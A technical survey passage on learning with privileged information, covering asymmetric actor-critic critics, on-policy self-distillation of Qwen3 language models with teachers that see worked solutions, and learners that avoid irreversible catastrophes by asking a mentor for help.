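V(h) = E[V(h, s)], averaged over the states s that are possible given h

*Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) shows that the critic doesn't need the separate memory network usually used to process the history. The policy bases its actions on its own memory, so a critic that receives this memory and the true state can produce unbiased estimates. In simulations of one quadcopter chasing another, this critic learned faster and performed better than one with a separate memory. In an arena with walls, it also slightly outperformed a critic that received only the state.

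The critic doesn't need the full state either. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the critic can use any signal that depends on the state without biasing the policy's updates. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen partial signals matched or outperformed the full state. This makes the method practical when a designer can measure only a few extra facts during training.

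Such critics often speed up learning, and the fact that their estimates are correct on average doesn't explain why. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) offers an explanation for critics that estimate value as a weighted sum of features, by analysing how quickly learning converges.

### Weighting the critic by belief

Even with an unbiased critic, the learner can need a great many episodes, because the plain method updates the policy only for histories the learner has encountered. With two actions and three possible observations, there are about 30 million histories by the tenth observation.

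Cai and colleagues argued that the number of episodes the plain method needs must grow faster than any polynomial, even in γ-observable tasks. The method does little computation per episode, so if it needed few episodes, it would solve these tasks quickly. Their proof rules that out by assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain logic problems are.

Their proposed repair doesn't depend on the hypothesis. It uses the hidden states first to learn a belief, and then to update the policy for every possible short memory, including those that the learner has not met:

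1. Policies that see the true state explore the simulator deliberately, and the algorithm estimates how states change and what the learner observes in each. From this it calculates b(s | z), the probability of state s given a memory z of the last L steps. It leaves out states that are too hard to reach, because it can't estimate them reliably.
2. The critic estimates Q(z, s, a), the value of action a for a given memory and state. The algorithm averages these values using the belief and updates the policy:

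new π(a | z) ∝ old π(a | z) · exp(η · Σ b(s | z) · Q(z, s, a))

The sum runs over states, and η sets the size of the update. For a plain parcel, gentle handling has an average value of 0.5 and quick handling 0.1. If the robot starts by choosing each equally often and η is 1, the first update raises the probability of gentle handling to 60%, and ten updates raise it to 98%. The perfect copy of the teacher stays at 50% because it averages the teacher's actions, whereas this method averages the values of actions and so accounts for how bad each mistake is.

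In a γ-observable task, the number of episodes needed to come within ε of the best policy available to the learner grows polynomially. Computing time grows faster, because the learner must remember on the order of log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ steps, and the number of possible memories grows exponentially with that length. With S = 100 states, H = 100 steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the learner must remember about 18 steps, ignoring constants, if γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.5, it must remember about 184, which is longer than the episode.

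Cai and colleagues tested the belief-weighted method only on tasks with two or three states and five or ten steps. On randomly generated tasks, it earned the highest rewards and needed few episodes. Plain distillation had the highest average reward on each of eight tasks that met the deterministic filter condition, though often by a small margin. On one, it scored 7.26, compared with 7.10 for the belief-weighted method and 6.41 for the plain asymmetric critic. Applying the belief-weighted method to camera images would take considerable further engineering.

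## Language models taught by a copy that has seen the solution

A language model can be its own teacher. One copy sees only a mathematics problem and writes an answer. Another copy also sees a worked solution, as privileged information, and corrects that answer token by token. Experiments in 2026 showed that this training can improve a model, but that the solution often contributes little to the improvement.

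### From a stronger teacher to a better-informed one

In on-policy distillation, the version of DAgger for text, a stronger model computes probabilities for the next token at every point in the learner's answer. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the stronger model's. This gives the learner a correction for every token, whereas a reward provides one number for the whole answer, but it requires running a second, usually larger model throughout training.

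Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, replaced the larger model with a copy of the learner that has more information. Their method, on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), repeats four steps:

1. The learner writes an answer y to a problem x, seeing only the problem.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the model from before training, receives the problem, a worked solution s and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way after understanding the solution.
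3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the learner's answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at each position.
4. An update moves the learner's probabilities towards the teacher's.

For an answer of T tokens, the loss is

loss = (1/T) Σ KL(π_0(· | x, s, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, y_<t))

Here π_0 is the teacher, π is the learner, y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and the sum runs over all positions. The KL divergence at one position is the sum of q·log(q/p) over every token in the vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability for the token and p is the learner's.

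Suppose the learner's next word is "so" with probability 0.6 and "wait" with probability 0.4. The teacher has seen the solution and has less reason to hesitate, so its probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The word "so" contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) = 0.365 to the divergence, and "wait" contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = −0.139, for a total of 0.226. The update makes "so" more likely and "wait" less likely.

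Zhao and colleagues found that words like these, which set the style of the reasoning, could dominate the loss at the expense of mathematical symbols. They therefore capped how much any one token can contribute to the loss at each position, which made training more stable.

### The first gains

Zhao and colleagues introduced OPSD in January 2026 and later published it at the machine learning conference ICML. They trained three open Qwen3 models and tested them on three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). The table gives average success rates on a single attempt. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same problem.

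| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best version | OPSD after 100 steps | OPSD, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

For each problem, OPSD used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens, while GRPO used eight of up to about 16,000 tokens each. On the smallest model, more than half of GRPO's batches soon provided no training signal, because the attempts at each problem were either all correct or all wrong.

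Only the smallest model improved by a wide margin. The "best version" columns also overstate both methods' performance, because they report whichever version scored highest during training. Each competition has only thirty problems, so one problem changes a score by over three points, as *One Symptom, Three Levers* points out.

*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue et al., 2026) compared on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) with GRPO over 50 training steps on the same problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD raised the success rate from 34.0% to 38.0% in 0.66 GPU-hours, and GRPO raised it to 37.1% in 114 GPU-hours. For Qwen3-8B, OPSD lowered the rate from 64.1% to 60.8%, and GRPO lowered it to 63.4%.

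In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the teacher differed from the learner in its style of reasoning as well as in having seen the solution, which complicates these results. Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which they answer more directly. The learner practised in non-thinking mode, the teacher scored the learner's answers in thinking mode, and the final tests used thinking mode.

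### Training on the teacher's own attempts

In February 2026, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues proposed π-Distill in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*. It is a method for models that act by calling tools, such as a program that looks up a customer's order. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so a smaller model can learn what they did but not why. Penaloza and colleagues turned records of a stronger model's actions into privileged information for the teacher, which received either the full tool calls, only the tools' names, or hints that the smaller model wrote after reading a successful record.

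In OPSD the learner writes the attempts, but in π-Distill the teacher writes them. One network plays both roles, with the privileged information in its prompt when it acts as the teacher. Training maximises

α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_learner

The teacher's objective, J_teacher, is its expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the learner. It trains the teacher to use the extra information, with a penalty for actions the learner is unlikely to take. The learner's objective, J_learner, makes the learner more likely to repeat the teacher's successful attempts and keeps its probabilities close to the teacher's. The coefficient α sets the balance between the two objectives. Even at α = 1, when only J_teacher is optimised, the learner can improve because it shares its parameters with the teacher.

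The teacher's attempts are especially useful when the learner rarely succeeds alone, because they include successes it can learn from. But they don't show the learner how to continue after its own mistakes. Training the teacher first and the learner afterwards worked less well in early experiments, partly because it was unclear which version of the teacher to copy.

Penaloza and colleagues tested π-Distill on simulated retail customer service and on travel planning. It outperformed the usual approach of fine-tuning on a stronger model's complete reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning, even though π-Distill does not use that reasoning. They also tested an on-policy version, also called OPSD, that adds a reward to self-distillation. It beat the usual approach only in some cases.

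### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

*PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) proves that a teacher can always succeed and still teach the learner nothing. The teacher is given the learner's complete attempt as well as the worked solution, so it has access to the end of the attempt even when it scores a token near the start.

In one example, a correct answer consists of T equal bits. The learner picks each bit at random, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T). For T = 10, only 2 of the 1,024 possible strings are correct, and the learner succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. The teacher looks at the last bit of the learner's attempt and recommends that bit at every position. If the teacher wrote an answer by this rule, it would write the same bit ten times and always succeed.

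Suppose the learner's attempt starts with 0, 1, 1. The last bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so over many attempts with this start, the teacher recommends each half the time. When a teacher acts on facts hidden from the learner, the learner imitates it best by averaging its recommendations. Here the average gives 0 and 1 a probability of one half each. The learner already assigns those probabilities, so distillation changes nothing.

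The learner could succeed every time by repeating its own first bit, which it can see. But the teacher's recommendations depend only on the last bit, so they never convey this strategy.

The size of the loss doesn't reveal the problem. Feng and colleagues show that the average divergence between teacher and learner has two parts:

average divergence = variation due to hidden information + divergence of the averaged teacher from the learner

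Training can reduce only the divergence of the averaged teacher from the learner. In the example, that divergence is zero, so there is nothing to learn, but the variation due to hidden information still produces a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, at every position.

Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which distillation helps. If the averaged teacher favours tokens from which the learner, continuing alone, is more likely to succeed, a small enough step towards that teacher raises the learner's success rate.

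### What the solution gives the teacher

In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) measured how much a worked solution helps a model finish an attempt. They cut off answers by two Qwen3 models at points from 10% to 90% of the way through. The same model then continued from the cut, and the information in its prompt varied. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer.

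| Information in the prompt | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Correct attempts, 1.7B | Correct attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Reasoning with the answer removed | 59% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

The solution helped a great deal with attempts that had originally failed, but very little with those that had succeeded. The reasoning helped partly by giving clues to the answer, because the number in the answer often appeared elsewhere in the solution. On problems where it didn't, the reasoning alone led to success in 51% of cases for the smaller model and 50% for the larger one. For the larger model, this was almost no better than continuing without help.

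The teacher's advantage is therefore greatest where it relies most on information the learner lacks. About 70% of OPSD's training attempts never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. OPSD improved average success by 3.05 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.98 for the one with 4 billion and 0.14 for the one with 8 billion.

A better-informed teacher can produce a worse learner. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 three kinds of help on 725 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts with each kind of help, and learners' AIME 2025 scores after training with each kind of teacher.

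| What the teacher saw | Teacher's success with this help | Learner's later score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 76.4% | 66% (baseline) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| Solution divided into subproblems | 99.2% | 63% |

Some of these learners referred to "the given solution" in their answers, although their prompts contained only the question. They had learned to write like a model with a solution in its prompt.

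Du and colleagues also found that about 3% of tokens accounted for more than half of the total difference in log probability between the teacher and the learner. In a separate test, they let a teacher continue for up to 16 tokens from points of strong disagreement. The continuations contained 507 explicit references to the hidden material and only 64 phrases that suggested a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily."

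### Training without the right solution

OPSD can still help when the teacher sees a solution to a different problem, which suggests that it doesn't work only by passing on what is in the solution. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*. They told the teacher that the example came from another problem and was not a hint. With Qwen3-8B, the success rate on AIME 2024 rose from 28.5% to 45.0% when the teacher saw the solution to the same problem, and to 55.8% when it saw solutions to other problems.

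They tested more variations with Qwen3-4B. Teacher and learner both used non-thinking mode, which rules out a difference in mode as the explanation.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| The right solution | 30.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Solutions to other problems | 31.5% | 30.6% | 16.1% |
| The same algebra solution every time | 35.8% | 31.9% | 17.7% |
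| That algebra solution with an error in it | 36.0% | 34.9% | 18.0% |
| Solutions to physics problems | 18.7% | 20.2% | 8.7% |
| The right answer without the reasoning | 18.7% | 17.9% | 9.2% |
| A solution to 1 + 1 | 5.2% | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Nothing | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The teacher needed an example of substantial mathematical reasoning, but the example could be irrelevant and even wrong. Ichihara and colleagues trained only one model for each row, so small differences between rows may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the failures of the physics and 1 + 1 examples, which show that extra text alone isn't enough.

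Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, tested a teacher that saw no solution. They also wrote six versions of the help for each of 5,319 problems, from the bare answer to a full record of the reasoning. As in the original OPSD experiments, the learner practised in non-thinking mode with a thinking teacher. After 100 steps, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 1.8 points with a teacher that saw only the problem, 1.7 with one that saw an answer to the wrong problem, 2.4 with the full record and 3.1 with a polished solution. The polished solution's 1.3-point advantage over the problem-only teacher was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested.

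Li and colleagues ran a similar test with three sizes of Qwen3. Average success in thinking mode rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4% when it did not, so about 70% of the gain did not require the solution.

The solution mattered more in some other settings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with SmolLM3-3B, a model from a different family, training with the full record scored two points higher after 50 steps than training without it. Li and colleagues found an average gain of 0.9 points across five models when the teacher saw the right solution, and a loss of 0.7 points when it saw an unrelated one, with matched modes and answers of up to 256 tokens. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, both the right and the unrelated solution lowered success by about one point.

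### Knowledge or a change of style

These results suggest two explanations for OPSD's gains. The learner may acquire knowledge from the solution. Alternatively, the extra text or the thinking mode may change how the teacher reasons, and the learner may pick up that change.

The mathematics allows for both. At the start of training, the teacher and the learner are the same model, so the signal for a token is

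log π_0(token | problem, solution, answer so far) − log π_0(token | problem, answer so far)

This measures how much the extra text changes the token's probability. It can be large for a useful step in the calculation, but also for a word like "wait", which a model uses less when given the answer. Hossain and colleagues found that the content of the solution accounted for 30% of the initial divergence for Qwen3-1.7B and only 17% for Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode accounted for 55% and the instructions around the solution for 15%.

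He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, argue that the teacher mainly affects how long the learner reasons. They kept all their models in non-thinking mode. Without the cap on each token's contribution, training brought Qwen3-1.7B closer to its teacher but lowered its success rate on AIME 2024 from 14.8% to about 9.4% and shortened its answers from 3,900 to 2,500 tokens. With the cap, the learners moved away from their teachers and improved. Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, and its answers grew from 5,800 to about 13,200 tokens.

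The earlier example with "so" and "wait" shows how a cap can reverse the direction of training. With a cap of 0.05, the contribution from "so" stays at 0.05 when the learner's probability of "so" changes slightly, which means it no longer pushes that probability up. The only part of the loss that can still fall is 0.1 × log(0.1/p), where p is the learner's probability of "wait", and it falls as p rises. The update therefore makes "wait" more likely, although the teacher gives it a lower probability than the learner does. He and colleagues show that the learner is in effect moving towards a different target, which in this example gives "wait" a probability of 0.46 instead of the teacher's 0.1.

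They then deliberately moved the learner away from the teacher by training it towards a target proportional to p²/q. In the example, this target gives "wait" a probability of 0.8. The table shows the best success rates on AIME 2024. The last column comes from Zhao and colleagues' tests of the same models in thinking mode, with slightly different sampling settings.

| Model | Before training | OPSD | Moving away from the teacher | Untrained model in thinking mode |
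|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.4% | 18.3% | 41.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1% | 27.5% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.1% | 48.5% | 73.8% | 75.8% |

Moving away from a teacher that had seen an irrelevant solution worked almost as well, even though the learner can't have gained knowledge of the right solution this way. The comparison with thinking mode suggests that the training instead recovered an ability the model already had. Longer reasoning helped only up to a point. With a stronger push away from the teacher, every answer eventually hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens and the success rate fell to zero.

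This evidence is strong for He and colleagues' setup but weaker for OPSD in general. Their cap was 10^−7, compared with 0.05 in the experiments by Hossain, Li and Zhang and their colleagues, so it blocked more of the teacher's influence. But Hossain and colleagues calculated that even the 0.05 cap removed at least 94% of the total positive contributions to the divergence.

Zhang and colleagues also found evidence that words such as "wait" do not explain everything. The teachers in their experiments made such words less likely whether training helped or harmed the learner. Reducing the weight of these words in the loss barely changed how often the learner used them.

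Changes in reasoning style seem to explain most of the gains on mathematics. The solution itself contributes less, and how much it contributes varies between models. Most of this evidence comes from Qwen3 models with at most eight billion parameters.

### Why thinking models often get worse

OPSD tends to help models trained to follow instructions and to harm those trained to reason at length. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes experiments by Kaur and colleagues in which privileged information lowered thinking models' success rate by up to a relative 17%. Li and colleagues compared matched pairs of models, with teacher and learner in the same mode. The table shows the percentage-point change in average success rate on four sets of competition problems.

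| Model | Training answers up to 256 tokens | Training answers up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −2.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | +1.1 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −5.1 | −9.6 |

A likely reason is that reasoning models depend on doubting and checking their work, which a teacher with the solution needs to do less. On average, the teacher gave a lower probability than the learner to 61% of the tokens that reasoning models wrote, compared with 44% for instruction-tuned models.

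When Zhang and colleagues kept the problems, solutions and final tests the same but let the learner practise in thinking mode, both Qwen3-1.7B and SmolLM3-3B got worse instead of improving. The learner's answers also became much longer, while the training loss still covered only their first 1,024 tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of mode from that of length.

OPSD can do much more damage to a model partway through its development. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, which raised its success rate to 34.7%. OPSD then reduced the rate to 2.0%, and most of the model's answers no longer had the required format.

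### Teachers that stay within the learner's reach

One remedy is to show the teacher something less specific than a full solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* cites a comparison by Yu and colleagues on C-Eval, a Chinese examination benchmark. Learners scored 71.3% when the teacher saw step-by-step hints, 63.0% when it saw nothing extra and 59.5% when it saw the final answer. The teacher was a stronger model than the learner, so the result may not apply to self-distillation. In Du and colleagues' test, the learner did no better when the teacher saw a complete plan than when it saw a full solution.

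Feedback on the learner's own attempt can be more useful than either. The same review describes work by Kara and Ersoy in which the teacher saw a critique that repeated the learner's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. This method scored 5.27 points higher than OPSD with a reference solution, because the teacher changed its probabilities mainly where the learner had gone wrong.

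Du and colleagues' method, AOPSD, reveals the solution to the teacher gradually. It first turns the solution into a graph of intermediate results, in which each result links to those it depends on. The teacher then sees only the results that the learner's attempt has already reached and those it could reach next.

AOPSD also checks tokens on which the teacher and the learner strongly disagree. The teacher writes a short continuation, and the learner calculates how surprising it is, as the average negative log probability L of its tokens. The weight of the disagreement in training is

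w = (L/β) · exp(1 − L/β)

The weight reaches its maximum of 1 when a continuation's surprise equals β. It falls to 0.41 at three times that level and to 0.25 at a tenth of it. Du and colleagues found that 91% of continuations with L of at least 4 relied on the hidden material. Across four competitions, AOPSD solved 72.5% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 65.8% for OPSD.

Hossain and colleagues instead changed which attempts the learner trains on. Their method, OASIS, generates eight answers to each problem and trains on the shortest correct one. The teacher usually sees one of the learner's failed attempts instead of a worked solution, so the method needs only the final answers. OASIS improved average success by 3.2 to 3.8 points at all three model sizes, and at eight billion parameters it did 3.05 points better than OPSD. However, the learner has to write many more answers.

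Another approach trains the teacher to succeed in ways that the learner could plausibly copy. Choudhury and Sodhi's LEAP, a 2024 method for language model agents, uses a teacher that has access to hidden facts but stays close to what the learner could do. Feng and colleagues' PAST applies this principle to self-distillation. When the learner's attempt is correct, PAST trains the teacher to agree with the learner, so that distillation preserves good behaviour. When the attempt is wrong, the teacher writes new answers and learns from which ones succeed. PAST also penalizes successful answers to which the learner would assign low probability. The learner then trains on its original attempts, using the updated teacher's probabilities.

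On the three competitions that Zhao and colleagues used, PAST raised the average success of Qwen3-1.7B from 38.6% to 48.4%, compared with 42.8% for OPSD. Showing the teacher the learner's attempt without training the teacher gave 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt gave 42.9%. Most of the gain over OPSD therefore required both. The gain was much smaller in a single run with Qwen3-4B, where PAST raised the average from 47.7% to 48.5% and lowered the score on AIME 2024.

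## Asking for help where mistakes cannot be undone

DAgger lets the learner make mistakes and learn from them, which works only if the learner gets another try. A learner that acts in the real world may have only one continuous run, in which a single wrong action can lead it into a trap it cannot escape. Such a learner needs its oracle, the mentor, mainly to find out which actions are safe to try.

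### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) explains the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner starts in front of two doors that look the same. One leads to a place where every later step earns 1 point, the other leads to a place where every later step earns nothing, and the learner cannot go back after choosing.

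Suppose the learner takes the left door with probability p. Over T steps, it loses about pT points if the left door leads to Hell, and about (1 − p)T if the right one does. Whatever p is, one of these losses is at least T/2. More computing power doesn't help, because the learner can't find out which door leads to Hell until it has chosen.

Refusing to choose doesn't help either. Suppose the learner can stay outside and earn half a point per step, and there is only one door, which leads to either Heaven or Hell. Going in earns half a point more per step than staying outside if the door leads to Heaven, and half a point less if it leads to Hell. The learner therefore risks losing reward whether it tries an untried action or ignores it.

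Most learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible mistakes by assumption. Some guarantees apply only if the learner can recover from any mistake, and others only if something resets it periodically. A third kind compares the learner with a better policy that starts from wherever the learner has ended up. A learner caught in a trap, a bad state it cannot leave, then counts as doing perfectly well, since no action there would earn more. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that algorithms with these guarantees eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. That is unacceptable for surgery or for controlling a spaceship if no simulator is accurate enough to train in.

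A mentor who knows where the doors lead can tell the learner which one to choose with a single answer. In a longer task, the learner must also decide when to ask, because asking at every step saves the mentor no work. It must also decide what an answer implies about situations in which it has not asked.

### Inferring safety from what the mentor might do

At each step in Kosoy's setting, the learner either acts or delegates to the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. If it delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the learner sees the mentor's action and what happens next.

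The learner starts with a finite list of N hypotheses, each describing how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that leads into a trap, so any action the mentor might take under a hypothesis is safe under that hypothesis. An action that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis is therefore safe whichever one is true.

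The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, the learner picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and adopts the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, the learner checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the learner acts. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities of the hypotheses from what it has seen.
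4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes only actions that pass the safety check until the interval ends, and delegates when there are none.

In the two-door example, one hypothesis is that the left door leads to Heaven, and the other is that the right door does. A safe mentor would never go right under the first hypothesis or left under the second, so neither action passes the check and the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor goes left, which rules out the second hypothesis.

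The mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, because Kosoy requires only that it take the best action with probability above some small ε. Suppose a slow road earns 0.5, a fast road earns 1 and a third road goes over a cliff. A cautious mentor takes the fast road one time in ten and the slow road otherwise, for an average of 0.55. Once the learner knows the mentor sometimes takes the fast road, it can take that road every time and earn 1. Kosoy's guarantee therefore compares the learner with the best possible policy instead of with the mentor.

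The number of delegations stays limited because each one is informative. Suppose the learner wants to take an action but the action fails the check. Then at least one hypothesis with a probability of η or more implies that the mentor never takes it, while the hypothesis the learner is following implies that the mentor takes it with a probability above ε. Watching the mentor reduces the learner's uncertainty by an amount of order ηε on average. The uncertainty starts at log N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order

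log N/(ηε)

A learner that discards unlikely hypotheses can act before it is completely certain, but it might discard the true one. The chance of this is at most about ηN. With 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the chance is at most about 10% and the limit on delegations is about 46,000, ignoring constants. Lowering η to 0.0001 reduces the chance to at most about 1% but raises the limit to about 460,000.

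Kosoy discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, which gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the designer chooses η and the interval length to suit γ, the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore cuts the average loss tenfold and requires ten times as many delegations.

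This shows that learning is possible despite traps, but the bound is far too loose to rely on. It grows with N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and non-fatal mistakes that lose little reward, it guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only when the horizon exceeds about 10^18 steps, ignoring a constant factor. Kosoy also assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that one of the learner's hypotheses is true.

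Another weakness of the safety check is that it depends only on whether the mentor might take an action, not how often. If a mentor has one chance in a billion of driving off the cliff, that action passes the check, and nothing then limits how often the learner chooses it. The theorem rules this out by requiring that the mentor's chance of entering a trap be exactly zero.

### When the mentor's answers do not carry over

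A learner in the real world rarely meets the same situation twice and may have no list of hypotheses. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can judge only how similar two situations are. They ignore rewards and consider only whether the learner avoids catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's model, each action has some probability of getting through the current step without catastrophe. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities. A small average risk is not good enough, because a learner that takes a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. They therefore require the learner's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the run gets longer. They also require the share of steps on which it asks for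 help to approach zero.

The learner never observes the risks, so it has to generalise from the mentor's answers. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in situation x, π is the mentor's policy, and L is a constant. Advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should also suit a 3.1 mm spot. If L is 0.2 per millimetre, following the same advice for the larger spot adds at most 0.02 to the probability of catastrophe.

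Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that with local generalization alone, in the worst case, any learner that asks on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. In their proof, they describe each situation by a number between 0 and 1, divide this range into many short sections, and toss a separate coin to choose the safe action in each. Both actions are safe at the edge of a section, and the wrong one becomes slightly riskier towards the middle. The risk therefore changes gradually, as local generalization requires, but the learner cannot use an answer from one section to work out the safe action in the next.

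Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections contain no question, so the learner has to guess there, and it guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000. Knowing L and the whole sequence of situations in advance wouldn't help.

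The mentor's policy in this construction has no pattern for the learner to find. The result changes if the mentor follows a rule the learner could learn from examples. Suppose the mentor operates whenever a measurement exceeds some fixed value. Every answer narrows the range in which that value can lie, so the learner can soon predict most answers.

Theorists use two numbers to measure how hard a set of policies is to learn. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the set has a policy for every way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner can be forced to make when it is told the right answer after each guess. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the learner can avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor, while asking less and less often, if the mentor's policy belongs to a known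 set with a finite Littlestone dimension. A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't cluster too tightly around a few hand-picked values. These are also the standard conditions for learning when no mistake is fatal. So with a mentor and local generalization, the risk of catastrophe doesn't make an otherwise learnable policy unlearnable.

### From predicting the mentor to earning rewards

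A learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the method to learners that must also earn rewards in an environment with traps. Their proof converts an ordinary prediction algorithm in three stages, called reductions. The running example has a million time steps, two actions, states described by a single number between 0 and 1, and L = 1. In this example, the prediction algorithm makes at most five mistakes if it sees the mentor's action after every guess.

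The first reduction is for a learner that sees the mentor's action only when it asks. The learner asks on randomly chosen steps and trains only on those. If it asks k times in T steps on average, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the number the original algorithm would make in k steps. With the paper's choice of k, about 31,600 in the example, this bound is about 158 mistakes.

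The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. Before the learner follows its prediction, it looks for an earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the predicted action. If there is none within a distance ε, the state is unfamiliar and the learner asks again. Local generalization then ensures that each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe. With ε = 0.001, the 158 mistakes add at most about 0.16. These checks require on the order of 2,000 more questions, because covering the range at that spacing takes about a thousand points for each action. In a run of ten billion steps, the same calculation gives an added risk of 0.016.

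The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that it also earns nearly as much as the mentor. The proof adds and subtracts the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states:

regret = (mentor's reward in its own states − mentor's reward in the learner's states) + (mentor's reward in the learner's states − learner's reward)

The first bracket measures how much worse the learner's states are, and the second how much worse its actions are. The paper assumes that the mentor's advice for one state leads to almost the same next states when the learner uses it in a similar one. A mistake then changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε, and the learner can lose at most 1 point on each remaining step. The first bracket is therefore at most 0.16 × 1,000,000, or about 160,000 points. The second is at most 158 points, one for each mistake. The bound on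 the average loss falls from 0.16 points per step over a million steps to 0.016 over ten billion.

This guarantee compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state and acts separately, so it counts past errors that some other guarantees ignore. A learner that went to Hell while the mentor went to Heaven would have a regret of almost T.

The cost of the method depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order

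T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The table shows what this means if every other factor in the bound is 1.

| Dimensions (n) | Exponent | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10^44 |

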